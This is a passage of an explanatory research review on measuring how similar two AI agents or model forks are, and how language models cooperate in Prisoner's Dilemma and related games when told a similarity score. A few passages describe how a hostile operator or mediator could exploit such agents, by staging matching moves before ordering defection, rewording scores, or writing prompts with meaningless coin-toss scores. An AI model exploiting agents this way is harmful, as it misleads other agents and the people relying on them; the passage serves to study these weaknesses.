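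How informative one program's output is about another's depends partly on how much work it saves the predictor. Suppose X and Y are hard, unrelated computations that each return 0 or 1, and Z returns 1 exactly when their outputs differ. In ordinary probability theory, learning Y's output alone leaves the probability that Z returns 1 at 0.5, because X is still equally likely to return 0 or 1. But a predictor with limited time can now spend all of it on X instead of dividing it between X and Y. If Y returns 0 and X in fact returns 1, the predictor's probability that Z returns 1 might rise from 0.5 to 0.8.

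A predictor that can read programs but lacks the time to run them could handle all four test partners. Given that the agent cooperates, it would assign a much higher probability to the near copy cooperating and a lower one to the contrarian cooperating, with no change for the accidental agreer or the unconditional defector. But the results depend entirely on the predictor, and TsviBT lists reasons to doubt that a suitable one exists. If the predictor is powerful enough to compute the partner's choice, nothing else gives it information about that choice. A predictor with more knowledge needs more time to use it, and with enough time it can compute the partner's choice.

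A further difficulty is that *b* always involves an output that the program doesn't return, because the agent will take only one of its two options. Suppose the predictor is nearly sure that two forks will cooperate, and is then told that one has defected. It might infer that the other will probably defect too, or it might infer that something odd has happened to the first fork and stop using it as evidence about the second. If it does the latter, *b* is close to 0 even for forks that almost always match. TsviBT raises this as a problem for the whole approach and thinks that the approach doesn't work as stated.

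Measuring the change in bits, as information theorists usually do, also loses the sign. If two agents each cooperate half the time, one choice carries 0.53 bits of information about the other whether they match in 90% of games or only 10%, although *b* is 0.8 in the first case and −0.8 in the second. The number of bits also depends on how predictable the agents were beforehand. Two agents that always match but defect 95% of the time share only 0.29 bits, even though *b* is 1.

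### Compressing two programs together

Another approach measures shared content by compression, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. The information distance between two programs is roughly the length of the shortest program that can turn either into the other. A near copy is close to the agent, while a program with a different design that agrees with the agent by accident is far away. This corrects the main fault of the trace formula. But the contrarian is also very close, because turning the agent into the contrarian takes only an instruction to reverse its answer.

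Meulemans and colleagues define a degree of functional similarity between an agent's policy and its environment, which includes the other agents. It is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability the agent gives to that policy and environment occurring together divided by the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to have either of two policies, and that its partner has the same one with probability 0.9. Each matching pair then has probability 0.45, where independence would give 0.25, so its degree of similarity is log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits. Each mismatched pair has probability 0.05 and a score of −2.3 bits. The negative score means that the agent considers the pair less likely than it would be under independence, not that the two policies choose opposite actions.

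These scores depend on what the agent believed beforehand. To avoid choosing those beliefs freely, Meulemans and colleagues use a prior that halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. The degree of similarity is then roughly

K(policy) + K(environment) − K(both together),

plus a constant, where K is Kolmogorov complexity. If two policies take 1,000 bits each to describe separately and 1,050 bits together, they share about 950 bits. Two unconditional defectors share very little, because each is so short that there is hardly anything to save, and here the measure gives a sensible answer.

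Choosing a prior now means choosing a programming language, since description lengths differ between languages. Changing the language can shift any length by only a limited amount, but that can matter a great deal for a particular pair of programs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any language, some policies and environments are similar to an arbitrarily high degree. This shows that an agent that prefers simple explanations will expect similarity, but it doesn't give a similarity score for two given agents.

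No algorithm can compute K in general. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program would then describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Ordinary compression software can give an upper limit on K, and for forks of one model it would show enormous overlap. A model with 70 billion weights stored at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, and a context of 10,000 words adds well under a megabyte. Two forks therefore compress together to about the size of one, even if one context contains the line "always defect" and the other doesn't. The amount of overlap doesn't determine *b*, because *b* depends on whether the shared part decides the choice.

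### Counting how often two agents agree

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) distinguishes representational similarity, which concerns two models' weights and internal activity, from functional similarity, which concerns their outputs on the same inputs. Functional measures work even when the models have different designs or secret weights. The simplest is the agreement rate, the share of test questions on which two agents give the same answer.

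The rate at which two agents agree can be a very misleading measure of how strongly their choices are linked. In the table below, the agents in the first pair each defect 95% of the time, independently of each other. The agents in the second pair each cooperate half the time.

| Share of games | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.25% | 45% |
| Only the agent cooperates | 4.75% | 5% |
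| Only the partner cooperates | 4.75% | 5% |
| Both defect | 90.25% | 45% |
| Agreement rate | 90.5% | 90% |
| *b* | 0 | 0.8 |

In the first pair, the partner cooperates in 5% of games whatever the agent does, so the difference is zero and the choices are not linked. In the second, the partner cooperates in 90% of the games in which the agent cooperates and in 10% of the others. This difference of 0.8 is far above the threshold of 1/2, even though the second pair agrees slightly less often than the first.

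Statisticians correct for this by subtracting the agreement that two independent agents would reach by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure from 1960, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is 90.5% for the first pair and 50% for the second, so kappa is 0 and 0.8, the same as *b*. Kappa and *b* are equal whenever both agents cooperate equally often. Otherwise they can differ, because each agent can have a different *b* while kappa is the same for both. Suppose one agent cooperates in half its games, and its partner cooperates in 60% of those games and never in the rest. The first agent's *b* is 0.6. When the partner cooperates, the first agent always does too, and when the partner defects, the first agent still cooperates 29% of the time, so the partner's *b* is 0.71. In a game with a threshold of 2/3, the partner should cooperate and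 the first agent should not, although kappa is 0.6 for both.

Goel and colleagues developed a related measure for multiple-choice tests, called CAPA. It accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how much probability each model puts on every option. Observed agreement is the chance that two separate random draws from the models' probabilities would match, and expected agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Using probabilities matters for forks that pick their words at random. If cooperation is counted as the right answer, two copies that each cooperate with probability 1/2 in every game would score 0, which agrees with *b*.

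Behavioural measures also work for the contrarian, which has an agreement rate of zero and a *b* of −1. Over many varied tests, an accidental agreer's matches fall to the chance level. Two unconditional defectors agree perfectly, but kappa is zero divided by zero, and *b* is undefined because neither program ever cooperated. Leaving both measures undefined seems right, since the record contains no evidence about what one program would do when the other cooperated.

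How often each agent cooperates also limits how large *b* can be. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a classical bound on how far two models' errors can overlap, and the same arithmetic applies to cooperation. If an agent cooperates in 50% of its games and its partner in 10%, the partner can cooperate in at most 20% of the games where the agent does. The agent's *b* then can't exceed 0.2, however similar their reasoning is.

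### What has to vary between tests

Correcting for chance doesn't remove the agreement that arises when cooperation is obviously the better choice in some games and defection in others. Suppose a test has equal numbers of each kind of game, and each agent makes the better choice in 95% of games, independently of the other. Over the whole test, each agent cooperates in half the games, and the two agents agree in 90.5% of all games. Kappa and *b* are therefore both 0.81, although *b* is 0 within each kind of game.

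Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found a gap of this kind in real models. They asked 15 models for rough estimates of quantities, collected 2.51 million answers, and measured each answer's error in powers of ten. Across 529 questions, the errors in two separate answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. After they subtracted the model's average error on each question in each run, the remaining errors had a correlation between −0.010 and +0.032, as expected from separate random draws.

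Subtracting only each question's average, ignoring which run an answer came from, left a correlation of up to 0.65. Some runs used a different version of the prompt, which affected all the answers in those runs. A shared prompt alone can therefore produce a sizeable correlation between answers that are independent given the prompt.

What a fork knows determines which of these figures is closest to its *b*. Few forks know how their model usually answers a given question. If a fork can't tell which way its model tends to err, its own answer is good evidence of that tendency, and so of its sibling's answer. The high correlation across questions then reflects something the fork is uncertain about.

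Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show more generally that measured correlation depends on the baseline. Earlier studies compared the agreement between language models with what their accuracy alone would predict. Jo and colleagues added the difficulty of each question to the baseline, since two unrelated models will both tend to fail on hard questions. With this change, most of the excess correlation shrank substantially, and some of it became slightly negative. They also prove that a rich enough baseline can explain away any dependence. For example, even perfect twins look independent if the baseline includes a hidden factor that determines whether both cooperate.

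The measured correlation also depends on which models are used to estimate how hard each question is. When Jo and colleagues used only OpenAI's models, those models hardly seemed correlated, because questions that all of them missed counted as hard. When they added models from other companies, they found that some of those questions were hard mainly for OpenAI's models, and the estimated correlation rose.

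Jo and colleagues conclude that such measurements are inherently subjective. But an agent deciding whether to cooperate has less freedom in choosing a baseline, because *b* is already relative to what the agent knows. If a fork knows that the game is hard, the baseline should include that difficulty. If it doesn't know that its model family shares a blind spot on such games, the blind spot is part of the link that *b* should measure.

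### Correlated errors in language models

Most evidence on how similar language models are comes from comparing their mistakes on questions with known answers. Researchers focus on mistakes because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On the other, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. Correcting these rates for chance, as kappa does, gives 0.40 and 0.34. On the second leaderboard, agreement on errors was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same underlying architecture.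 It was also higher for more accurate models, even those from different companies.

Two models' behaviour can suggest a connection that isn't apparent from their labels. For example, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA in 130 models. The more accurate a model was, the more its mistakes resembled those of similarly accurate models from other developers. The overlap can be very large in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

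A random-choice baseline can overstate how strongly two models are linked, because both might prefer, say, the first option on a list. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) therefore used a baseline that keeps each model's own pattern of wrong answers but shuffles them between questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude models still seemed to share some errors, but there were only 46 questions, and not every comparison was statistically significant. The same correction is right for games, because two agents that usually defect will often defect together even if their choices aren't linked.

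Some studies report the correlation between errors directly, which is easier to compare with *b*. For two models that err equally often, this correlation is the probability that one errs when the other does, minus the probability that it errs when the other doesn't. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models grading text, with pairs ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. Because their errors were correlated, the nine judges provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

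Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 models whether statements were true. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the same judgement from each model's internal activity. For one type of probe, the errors had a correlation of 0.28 between models, compared with 0.25 for the models' written answers. For the other type, the correlation between internal readings was 0.12 higher than the correlation between answers, although up to about 0.04 of the correlation between those probes may have come from training them on the same statements. As far as these probes could detect, models that gave the same wrong answer were therefore not reasoning independently.

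With the first type of probe, errors correlated at 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. The modest difference suggests that a shared developer or ancestor explains only part of the resemblance. Probes cover a single judgement, so they are weak evidence of whether two models' internal activity is similar overall. Even complete internal similarity would leave *b* uncertain, because a contrarian has the same internal activity as the agent until its last step.

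These correlations don't give a value of *b* for any particular game. The studies measured how errors vary across many questions, while an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma faces one game that it can see. Good models also tend to agree on factual questions because those have right answers, but models that reason equally well may disagree about whether to defect. If 0.39 were the value of *b*, it would be too low for cooperation in the standard table but enough in a game with a threshold of 1/5. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) notes that fewer studies have examined the similarity of models in strategic settings. The evidence still makes a positive *b* plausible for many pairs of models, especially where a tempting argument could mislead both in the same way.

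Forks of one model should usually be more closely linked than separately trained models. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, the correlation of errors across questions was 0.906 for two answers from the same model and 0.591 for answers from different models. To estimate *b* for a pair of forks directly, a developer could fix one game and run it with many pairs of contexts like those the forks will really have. The developer could then group the results by what a fork can know about itself in advance and, within each group, compare the partner's cooperation rate when the fork cooperates with its rate when the fork defects.

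Such a test needs many runs if one choice is rare. If forks cooperate in 5% of games, a given fork will cooperate in only about 50 games out of a thousand. If its partner cooperated in half of those, the estimate of that share would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is enough to put *b* on the wrong side of a threshold.

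## Agents that infer similarity by predicting themselves

A fork created mid-task may have a record of earlier rounds and can try to predict its own behaviour, even though it can't run a thousand test games with its sibling. Meulemans and colleagues at Google describe an agent that uses both sources to estimate, as it plays, how its choices correlate with the other agent's.

### Treating oneself as part of the world

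In the usual theory of learning agents, an agent assigns probabilities to hypotheses about its environment and updates these probabilities when it observes something. It does not treat its own actions as evidence about the environment, because it regards them as its free choice. Meulemans and colleagues call such an agent decoupled.

Their alternative is the embedded Bayesian agent, whose hypotheses each describe a whole universe, including the agent's own policy and those of other agents. The agent is therefore also uncertain about which policy it is running. In each round, it calculates its expected payoff given each action it might take and chooses the action with the highest. It then updates its beliefs on both its action and what it observes.

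Suppose the agent thinks two universes are equally likely, one in which both players cooperate and one in which both defect. The agent's choice doesn't cause the partner's in either universe. But if the agent cooperates, it can rule out the second universe and should expect its partner to cooperate, so *b* is 1. If the agent instead gives equal probability to all four combinations of choices, cooperating rules out two of them but leaves the partner's choice as uncertain as before, so *b* is 0.

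An agent that predicts its own actions therefore treats them as evidence about other agents only if its beliefs about its own policy are linked to its beliefs about theirs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded agent without such links behaves exactly like a decoupled one.

The embedded agent follows EDT. Meulemans and colleagues argue that CDT suits an agent outside the system it is modelling, but that an agent inside the system shouldn't treat its deliberation as an intervention from outside. They think their approach captures much of what FDT aims for without FDT's counterfactuals. The agent doesn't know which program it is running, so it never has to suppose that a known program returns something other than its actual output.

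They add that linked beliefs predict at least as well as the same beliefs with the links removed, on average over the universes the agent considers possible, weighted by its initial beliefs. But a causal decision theorist can accept this and use linked beliefs to predict a twin's choice, while denying that these beliefs are a reason to cooperate.

### Learning from matching moves

Meulemans and colleagues show how the inference works in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs. Each agent cares only about its payoff in the current round, so it has no reason to reward or punish its partner and uses past rounds only as evidence.

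Each agent starts with a probability α that its partner is an exact copy. Otherwise, it assumes that the partner's policy is an independent draw from the same pool of deterministic policies as its own. Let *m* be the probability that a policy from the pool would have made one player's moves so far. If the two players have matched in every round, the copy hypothesis needs only one policy to fit the record, which has probability α*m*. The other hypothesis needs two separate policies to fit it, which has probability (1 − α)*m*². The probability that the partner is a copy is therefore

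α / (α + (1 − α)*m*).

This is also the agent's *b*, because *b* is 1 for a copy and 0 for an independent partner. The agent cooperates when *b* exceeds 1/2, the usual threshold for this table.

Suppose α is 10%, and each round of mutual defection halves *m*.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | *m* | *b* | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | Defect |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.18 | Defect |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.31 | Defect |
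| 3 | 1/8 | 0.47 | Defect |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.64 | Cooperate |

Two such agents defect for four rounds and then cooperate in every later round. They switch at the same time because they start with the same beliefs and follow the same deterministic rule. Further matching moves can't raise *m*, so *b* never falls back below the threshold.

Cooperation may never begin if policies that keep defecting against a defector are common in the pool, because matching defections are then weak evidence that the other agent is a copy. If such policies have 20% of the pool's probability, *m* can't fall below 0.2. The agents then cooperate only if α exceeds 1/6, so with an α of 10% they defect forever.

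The result therefore depends heavily on α. Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large, because simpler hypotheses deserve more initial belief and the description of a universe with two identical agents is only about half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. This argument gives more initial belief to exact copies, which deployed agents seldom meet. An agent that knows how operators deploy its model should also use that information, which might justify a much lower α.

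### Two kinds of embedded equilibrium

In a single-round Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each agent believes "I cooperate if and only if my partner does." It can represent this belief by giving probability 1 − ε to both cooperating, ε to both defecting, and zero to a mismatch. Its expected payoff is then 2 given that it cooperates and 1 given that it defects, however small ε is. Both agents therefore cooperate, and each sees its partner do what it predicted.

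As ε approaches zero, the agents' predictions about what will happen become exactly right, but each still expects its partner to defect if it defects itself. Spohn's dependency equilibria use limits in the same way. Meulemans and colleagues call the result a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy must be the best one according to its own beliefs, conditional on its actions, and those beliefs must give the correct probabilities for everything the agents will actually observe. Agents may have different beliefs about actions that nobody takes.

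An embedded equilibrium removes that freedom. The agents know each other's actual policies and share a probability distribution over the universes that are possible given how the agents are related. For example, a designer might require both agents to run the same policy. An agent uses the actual policies to evaluate actions it sometimes takes and the shared distribution to evaluate actions it never takes.

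Mutual cooperation between twins is an embedded equilibrium if the shared distribution implies that they always choose the same action. But every ordinary Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium under a distribution that treats the players as independent, so mutual defection qualifies too. The difficult part for forks is deciding which distribution is right for two particular agents, and the definition doesn't determine this.

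### When learning leads to an equilibrium

Meulemans and colleagues prove their main convergence theorem for infinitely repeated games in which every player sees all the moves and knows its own payoffs. Under two conditions, embedded agents' policies and beliefs eventually come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium of the rest of the game, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. If all the agents make the same predictions from the same history, their behaviour also comes close to an embedded equilibrium. Decoupled agents instead approach a Nash equilibrium, as Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993. When only the current round's payoff matters, as in the example above, this equilibrium is mutual defection.

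One condition is that an agent must give each of its possible actions a positive probability, because it cannot calculate what to expect given an action with probability zero. The other, called the grain of truth, is that for some fixed positive number *C*, the agent must give every possible history at least *C* times its true probability. An agent that starts with a positive probability for the true universe meets this condition.

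The grain of truth is hard to guarantee because the true universe contains the agents' own policies, which depend on their beliefs. Suppose agent A's policy is missing from agent B's hypotheses. Adding it changes B's beliefs and may change B's policy, which may then be missing from A's hypotheses. This problem doesn't arise in the repeated example because the pool contains policies that defect for some number of rounds and then cooperate forever.

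For the general case, Meulemans and colleagues construct an ideal predictor that can reason consistently about agents that use it. No computer can run these ideal agents, and they must all rely on the same underlying predictor. Meulemans and colleagues expect that practical systems will probably violate the grain-of-truth condition, and they leave open how much of the benefit remains when the ideal agents are approximated.

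### Beliefs that nobody tests

Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees accurate predictions only about what actually happens. Twins who always cooperate never find out what would have happened if one had defected. They may keep believing that the other would have defected too only because neither ever defects.

This worry grows if agents must also learn their rewards from experience. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies, in any environment, is then a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. For example, an agent that is sure any change in its behaviour would be disastrous will never change it, and so will never discover its mistake. An embedded agent may be especially prone to this, because it can treat its own deviation as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Being part of a subjective equilibrium is therefore no evidence that a policy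 is good.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents need to explore. Bayesian agents already have some reason to try things to learn, but this often isn't enough to overcome a belief that an action would be catastrophic. A stronger method is Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. The researchers propose adapting this method to embedded agents but haven't yet done so, and they warn that random exploration can be unsafe.

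Twins also learn little about their similarity from exploration. If each twin decides at random when to experiment, one will sometimes defect while the other cooperates. The defector then gets 3 and learns that its partner doesn't match a random defection, but not whether its partner would match a defection that came from their shared reasoning. If the twins use the same random numbers, they will defect together, but that shows only that the random numbers matched. The developer's test of many pairs of forks is more informative because it can include cases where a fork defects after its normal reasoning.

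### Cooperation among learned agents

Like an embedded agent, a language model can predict both its own next action and what it will observe, because both appear as text in one sequence. But training adjusts the model's weights in small steps on batches of data, rather than updating a complete set of hypotheses on one continuous history.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) developed a practical approximation in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents use the full history of play, and combine a learned model of the sequence of actions and observations with planning that improves on the behaviour the model predicts. Agents that learn about each other can also cooperate without relying on similarity. Weis and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents learned to cooperate by anticipating and shaping how their partners learn. Cooperating now is then worthwhile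 because it makes the partner behave better later, which is a reason even a causal reasoner can accept.

In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that agents based on foundation models (large, broadly trained models, such as language models) consistently settled into stable cooperation when they planned optimally in simplified social dilemmas. Classical game theory predicts mutual defection in these dilemmas. The researchers propose that each agent infers from behaviour whether its partner is similar and, while planning, treats its own decision to cooperate as evidence that a similar partner will do the same.

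Cooperation alone can't confirm this explanation. Meulemans and colleagues (2025) describe a decoupled agent that gives probability α to an environment that copies its moves. After the same matching history, this agent has the same condition for cooperating as the embedded agent, so it cooperates in the same rounds. However, it does so because it wrongly believes that its choice causes its partner's.

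An experiment could separate these explanations by changing the rules of the game. If the agents care only about the current round, they gain nothing from shaping their partner's later behaviour. If the partner's move is sealed before the agent chooses, the partner can't be copying the agent's choice. An agent that still cooperates under both rules is more likely to be relying on similarity.

In *CoopEval*, a 2026 benchmark of mechanisms for sustaining cooperation, recent language models consistently defected in single-round social dilemmas, with or without extended reasoning. This is compatible with the theory of embedded agents. Before the first round, there is no history to learn from and *b* equals α, so an agent that thinks its partner is probably not a copy should defect in the standard table. But the result suggests that the cooperation in the August experiments depended on planning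 or repeated interaction, and that such models do not cooperate by default.

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* covers 276 pairs of language models in eight games. Pairs with more similar internal representations cooperated significantly more, and differences in the models' performance did not explain the effect. These pairs also produced less novel and creative results. The findings don't show that the models noticed their similarity, because similar models may simply work together more easily without inferring how their partners decide.

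Models may also judge their similarity to others poorly. Kundu and colleagues asked language models to rate how similar they were to another model by reading its reasoning, and the models systematically gave high ratings. An agent that overestimates *b* in this way will cooperate with partners that defect.

### What a fork can learn from its own record

A fork that could make these inferences well would not need anyone to give it a similarity score. But the choice between "exact copy" and "independent partner" is too crude for forks. Exact deterministic copies with the same view of the game never make different moves, so a single mismatch rules out the copy hypothesis and permanently reduces *b* to zero.

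A fork needs hypotheses about partners that are similar but not identical. Suppose it thinks its partner is equally likely to be a close sibling, which matches the fork's choice in 90% of rounds whichever choice the fork makes, or a stranger, which tosses a coin. *b* is 0.8 for a close sibling and 0 for a stranger. With these hypotheses, the fork's estimate changes gradually.

| Record of play | Probability of a close sibling | *b* |
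|---|---|---|
| No rounds yet | 50% | 0.40 |
| Five matches | 95% | 0.76 |
| Five matches, then one mismatch | 79% | 0.63 |
| Five matches, then two mismatches | 43% | 0.34 |

In the standard table, this fork should still cooperate after the first mismatch but not after the second. In a game with a threshold of 1/5, it should cooperate in all four cases.

The estimate's reliability depends on which hypotheses the fork considers. If the fork doesn't consider that its partner might be matching its moves on purpose, a hostile operator can exploit it. The operator could have the partner match the fork's moves while little is at stake, then order it to defect when the payoffs are large. The earlier matches would have made the fork more confident that its partner would keep matching it.

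A long record of cooperation can also weaken the case for cooperating if forks choose partly at random. Once a fork is nearly certain that the policy it shares with its sibling recommends cooperating, its own defection would probably be a random slip. The defection would then be little evidence about the sibling, which leaves *b* close to zero. This screening-off problem doesn't arise in the example with exact copies, because every policy in the pool is deterministic. An unexpected defection there must come from the policy itself, so a copy would defect too.

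The fork can avoid this problem if it can tell its random slips from its deliberate decisions. A deliberate defection would still be strong evidence about a sibling that reasons the same way. But a record of moves doesn't show how the sibling reached them, so the fork would need some other evidence that they reason alike.

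## How language models respond to information about similarity

A fork that can't tell from its own record how its partner reasons might instead get a similarity score from an operator or mediator. The score helps only if the fork uses it sensibly. Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models do so by giving them scores from 0% to 100% before a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Nine models and one sentence about similarity

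Kundu and colleagues used the standard payoffs, labelled the actions A0 and A1, and instructed each model to maximise its own points. They told the model that "the other agent's decision-making is X% similar to yours", and explained that the percentage described how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. They also said that each agent was independently pursuing its own points and that the other agent saw the same information. The model replied with a probability for each action. The researchers varied X in steps of ten percentage points and collected ten replies from each model at each value.

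The researchers first wrote only "you are X% similar to your opponent", which models interpreted in at least three ways: as a vague likeness in style or values, as the chance that the two answers were correlated, or as the chance that both agents drew their answers from the same distribution. Each interpretation calls for a different calculation, so the researchers kept rewriting the sentence until models treated the score in most replies as a fact about how the agents decide.

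| Model | Cooperation as the score rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From 0% to 100%, with a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | From 0% to 100%, spread over several scores |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | From 0% to 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Up to 70% at a score of 80%, then back to 0% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0% at every score |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, with a slow rise |

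The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at similarity scores somewhere between 60% and 80%. When the researchers left similarity out of the prompt, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time, so these six cooperated because of the added sentence.

Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated in some replies when the researchers told them that a similarity score existed but was currently unavailable. Merely mentioning that somebody had compared the two agents seems to have been enough to prompt this cooperation.

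Ten replies give only a rough estimate. If each reply were a simple choice to cooperate or defect, an observed rate of 70% would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The exact height of Claude's peak is therefore uncertain, but the fall to zero at higher scores is too large to be chance.

### The reasons the models gave

A model might cooperate with a similar partner out of generosity or because it expects a higher payoff. To find out which, Kundu and colleagues had another language model check each written chain of reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important in every model's reasoning at every similarity score, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Arguments that symmetrical players will reach the same decision became steadily more common as the score rose and appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning.

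Citing earlier research, Long and Teplica (2025) note in *The AI in the Mirror* that a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to what produced its answer. But the models' choices suggest the same motive as their reasoning does. An altruist would have cooperated at low similarity scores too, since its partner gains just as much from its help.

In many replies, the models calculated payoffs as an evidential reasoner would. At a score of 40%, Qwen assumed that its partner would copy it 40% of the time and otherwise defect. It valued cooperating at 0.8 and defecting at 1, calculated a threshold of 50%, and defected. At 80%, Claude compared 1.6 for cooperating with 1.4 for defecting, which is correct for a partner that does the opposite whenever it doesn't match. At 50%, Kimi calculated that the two options were equally good. It cooperated in one reply, and in another it defected because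 defecting has the better worst case.

GPT 5.4 mini gave quite a different argument, even at a score of 100%: defection is better whatever the other player does, and both players reason the same way, so both will defect. Claude also gave this argument in replies at 100%. A model that reasons this way chooses by dominance and only then uses the similarity to predict the other player's choice. Two such models will both defect, so their predictions will be correct, but two evidential reasoners who predict that they will both cooperate are also correct. A score of 100% rules out mismatched choices, but it doesn't settle which argument the agents should follow.

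Claude's cooperation may have collapsed at the top of the scale because a model told that both players reason identically is prone to think that both will notice that defection is dominant. A model told there is an 80% chance that the other player will reach its conclusion is more likely to compare expected payoffs.

More reasoning made at least one model more consistent. Kundu and colleagues ran Gemini at four levels of effort, from an immediate answer to long deliberation. It switched to cooperation most gradually at low effort. At high effort, it defected below a similarity score of 50% and cooperated above it, as the *b*-similarity equilibrium predicts.

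### Different payoffs, words and games

The models also responded to payoffs much as the formula implies. Multiplying every payoff by three or ten, which leaves the threshold unchanged, did not qualitatively change their behaviour. When the researchers raised what each player gains from the other's cooperation, which lowered the threshold to 1/5 or 1/10, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma came close to full cooperation once scores reached 10% to 30%, but GPT 5.4 mini still never cooperated.

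Another version replaced the points with a ranking of the four outcomes, which is too little information to calculate a threshold. The models mostly invented payoffs, usually the standard ones, and then behaved much as before, though they cooperated less around the switch.

Some models responded differently when told how different a partner was instead of how similar, even though "30% different" and "70% similar" mean the same thing. With the "different" wording, Gemini's behaviour hardly changed and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less, but Gemma cooperated only with partners that were 0% different, and Claude always defected. A mediator could therefore reduce cooperation from Gemma and Claude without saying anything false.

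The three-player public goods game was the hardest for the models. Gemini still contributed at high rates once the similarity score reached 60%, but the contribution rates of DeepSeek and Gemma never exceeded 42%, and Claude stopped contributing altogether. Kundu and colleagues point out that with two partners who are each 50% similar, the chance that both follow is only 25%. But there is also a 50% chance that exactly one follows, in which case a contributor breaks even. Counting all the cases gives a threshold of 1/2, the same as in the two-player game. A model that bases its choice only on the chance that both partners follow will therefore contribute too little.

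Some models also misread low scores. In the formula, a similarity of zero means that the partner chooses independently. In Chicken, an independent driver should swerve 90% of the time, and most models did roughly that when the researchers didn't mention similarity. At a score of 0%, Gemini swerved only 70% of the time and Gemma never did. The reasoning was that a completely different driver would do the opposite, so going straight was safe. Two copies of Gemma that both saw this score would crash every time. Low scores also made models less likely to hunt the stag in the Stag Hunt, although mutual stag hunting remains an equilibrium between independent players.

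In the Traveler's Dilemma, Gemini behaved much as it had in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Gemma chose the cooperative price only at a similarity score of 100%, and then only about 60% of the time. DeepSeek mostly undercut at that score. High similarity therefore doesn't reliably produce cooperation when there are more than two actions.

### A score made from coin tosses

A sensible agent should care where its similarity score came from. Kundu and colleagues next attributed each score to one of ten sources. Seven were published question sets, covering topics such as moral dilemmas, personality, career interests and Newcomb's problem. The eighth, probably the most relevant, was a test of how each agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma at every similarity score. The last two were sequences of coin tosses and die rolls that an outside process had generated and assigned to each agent, so they contained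 no information about either agent. The researchers still invented the scores, so they could pair every score with every source.

The prompt contained descriptions of all the tests, the rate at which two random guessers would agree, and an instruction to think hard about how important the test was. The supposed source of the similarity score made little difference, though the models cooperated at slightly lower scores when it was the game itself, the Newcomb questions or a set of very hard academic questions. Claude's earlier peak disappeared, and its cooperation rose with the score and stayed generally high from 60% upwards. Its earlier collapse at high scores therefore depended on the exact prompt.

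Gemini and Claude also cooperated based on matching coin tosses and die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated these scores as noise, though they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the match was 100%. Kundu and colleagues call this cooperation almost superstitious and compare it to a finding that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

The models may be less gullible than the experiment suggests, for two reasons. First, after naming the coin tosses as the source, the researchers still wrote that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar and repeated what this meant, so a model could ignore the score only by rejecting a statement in its instructions. Second, a perfect match between two runs of a hundred fair tosses is so unlikely that a careful reader might suspect a hidden link between the agents. The practical danger remains,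 because an operator who wanted to exploit an agent could write such a prompt.

### Scores computed from real answers

To test the effect of real similarity scores, Kundu and colleagues had five of the models answer 150 questions from each of four sets and calculated an agreement rate for each pair. Separately, they showed each model another model's answers, reasoning or both, and asked it to rate their similarity from 0 to 100. The rating model didn't see its own answers and didn't know that its rating would matter later. The models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma knowing only the resulting score.

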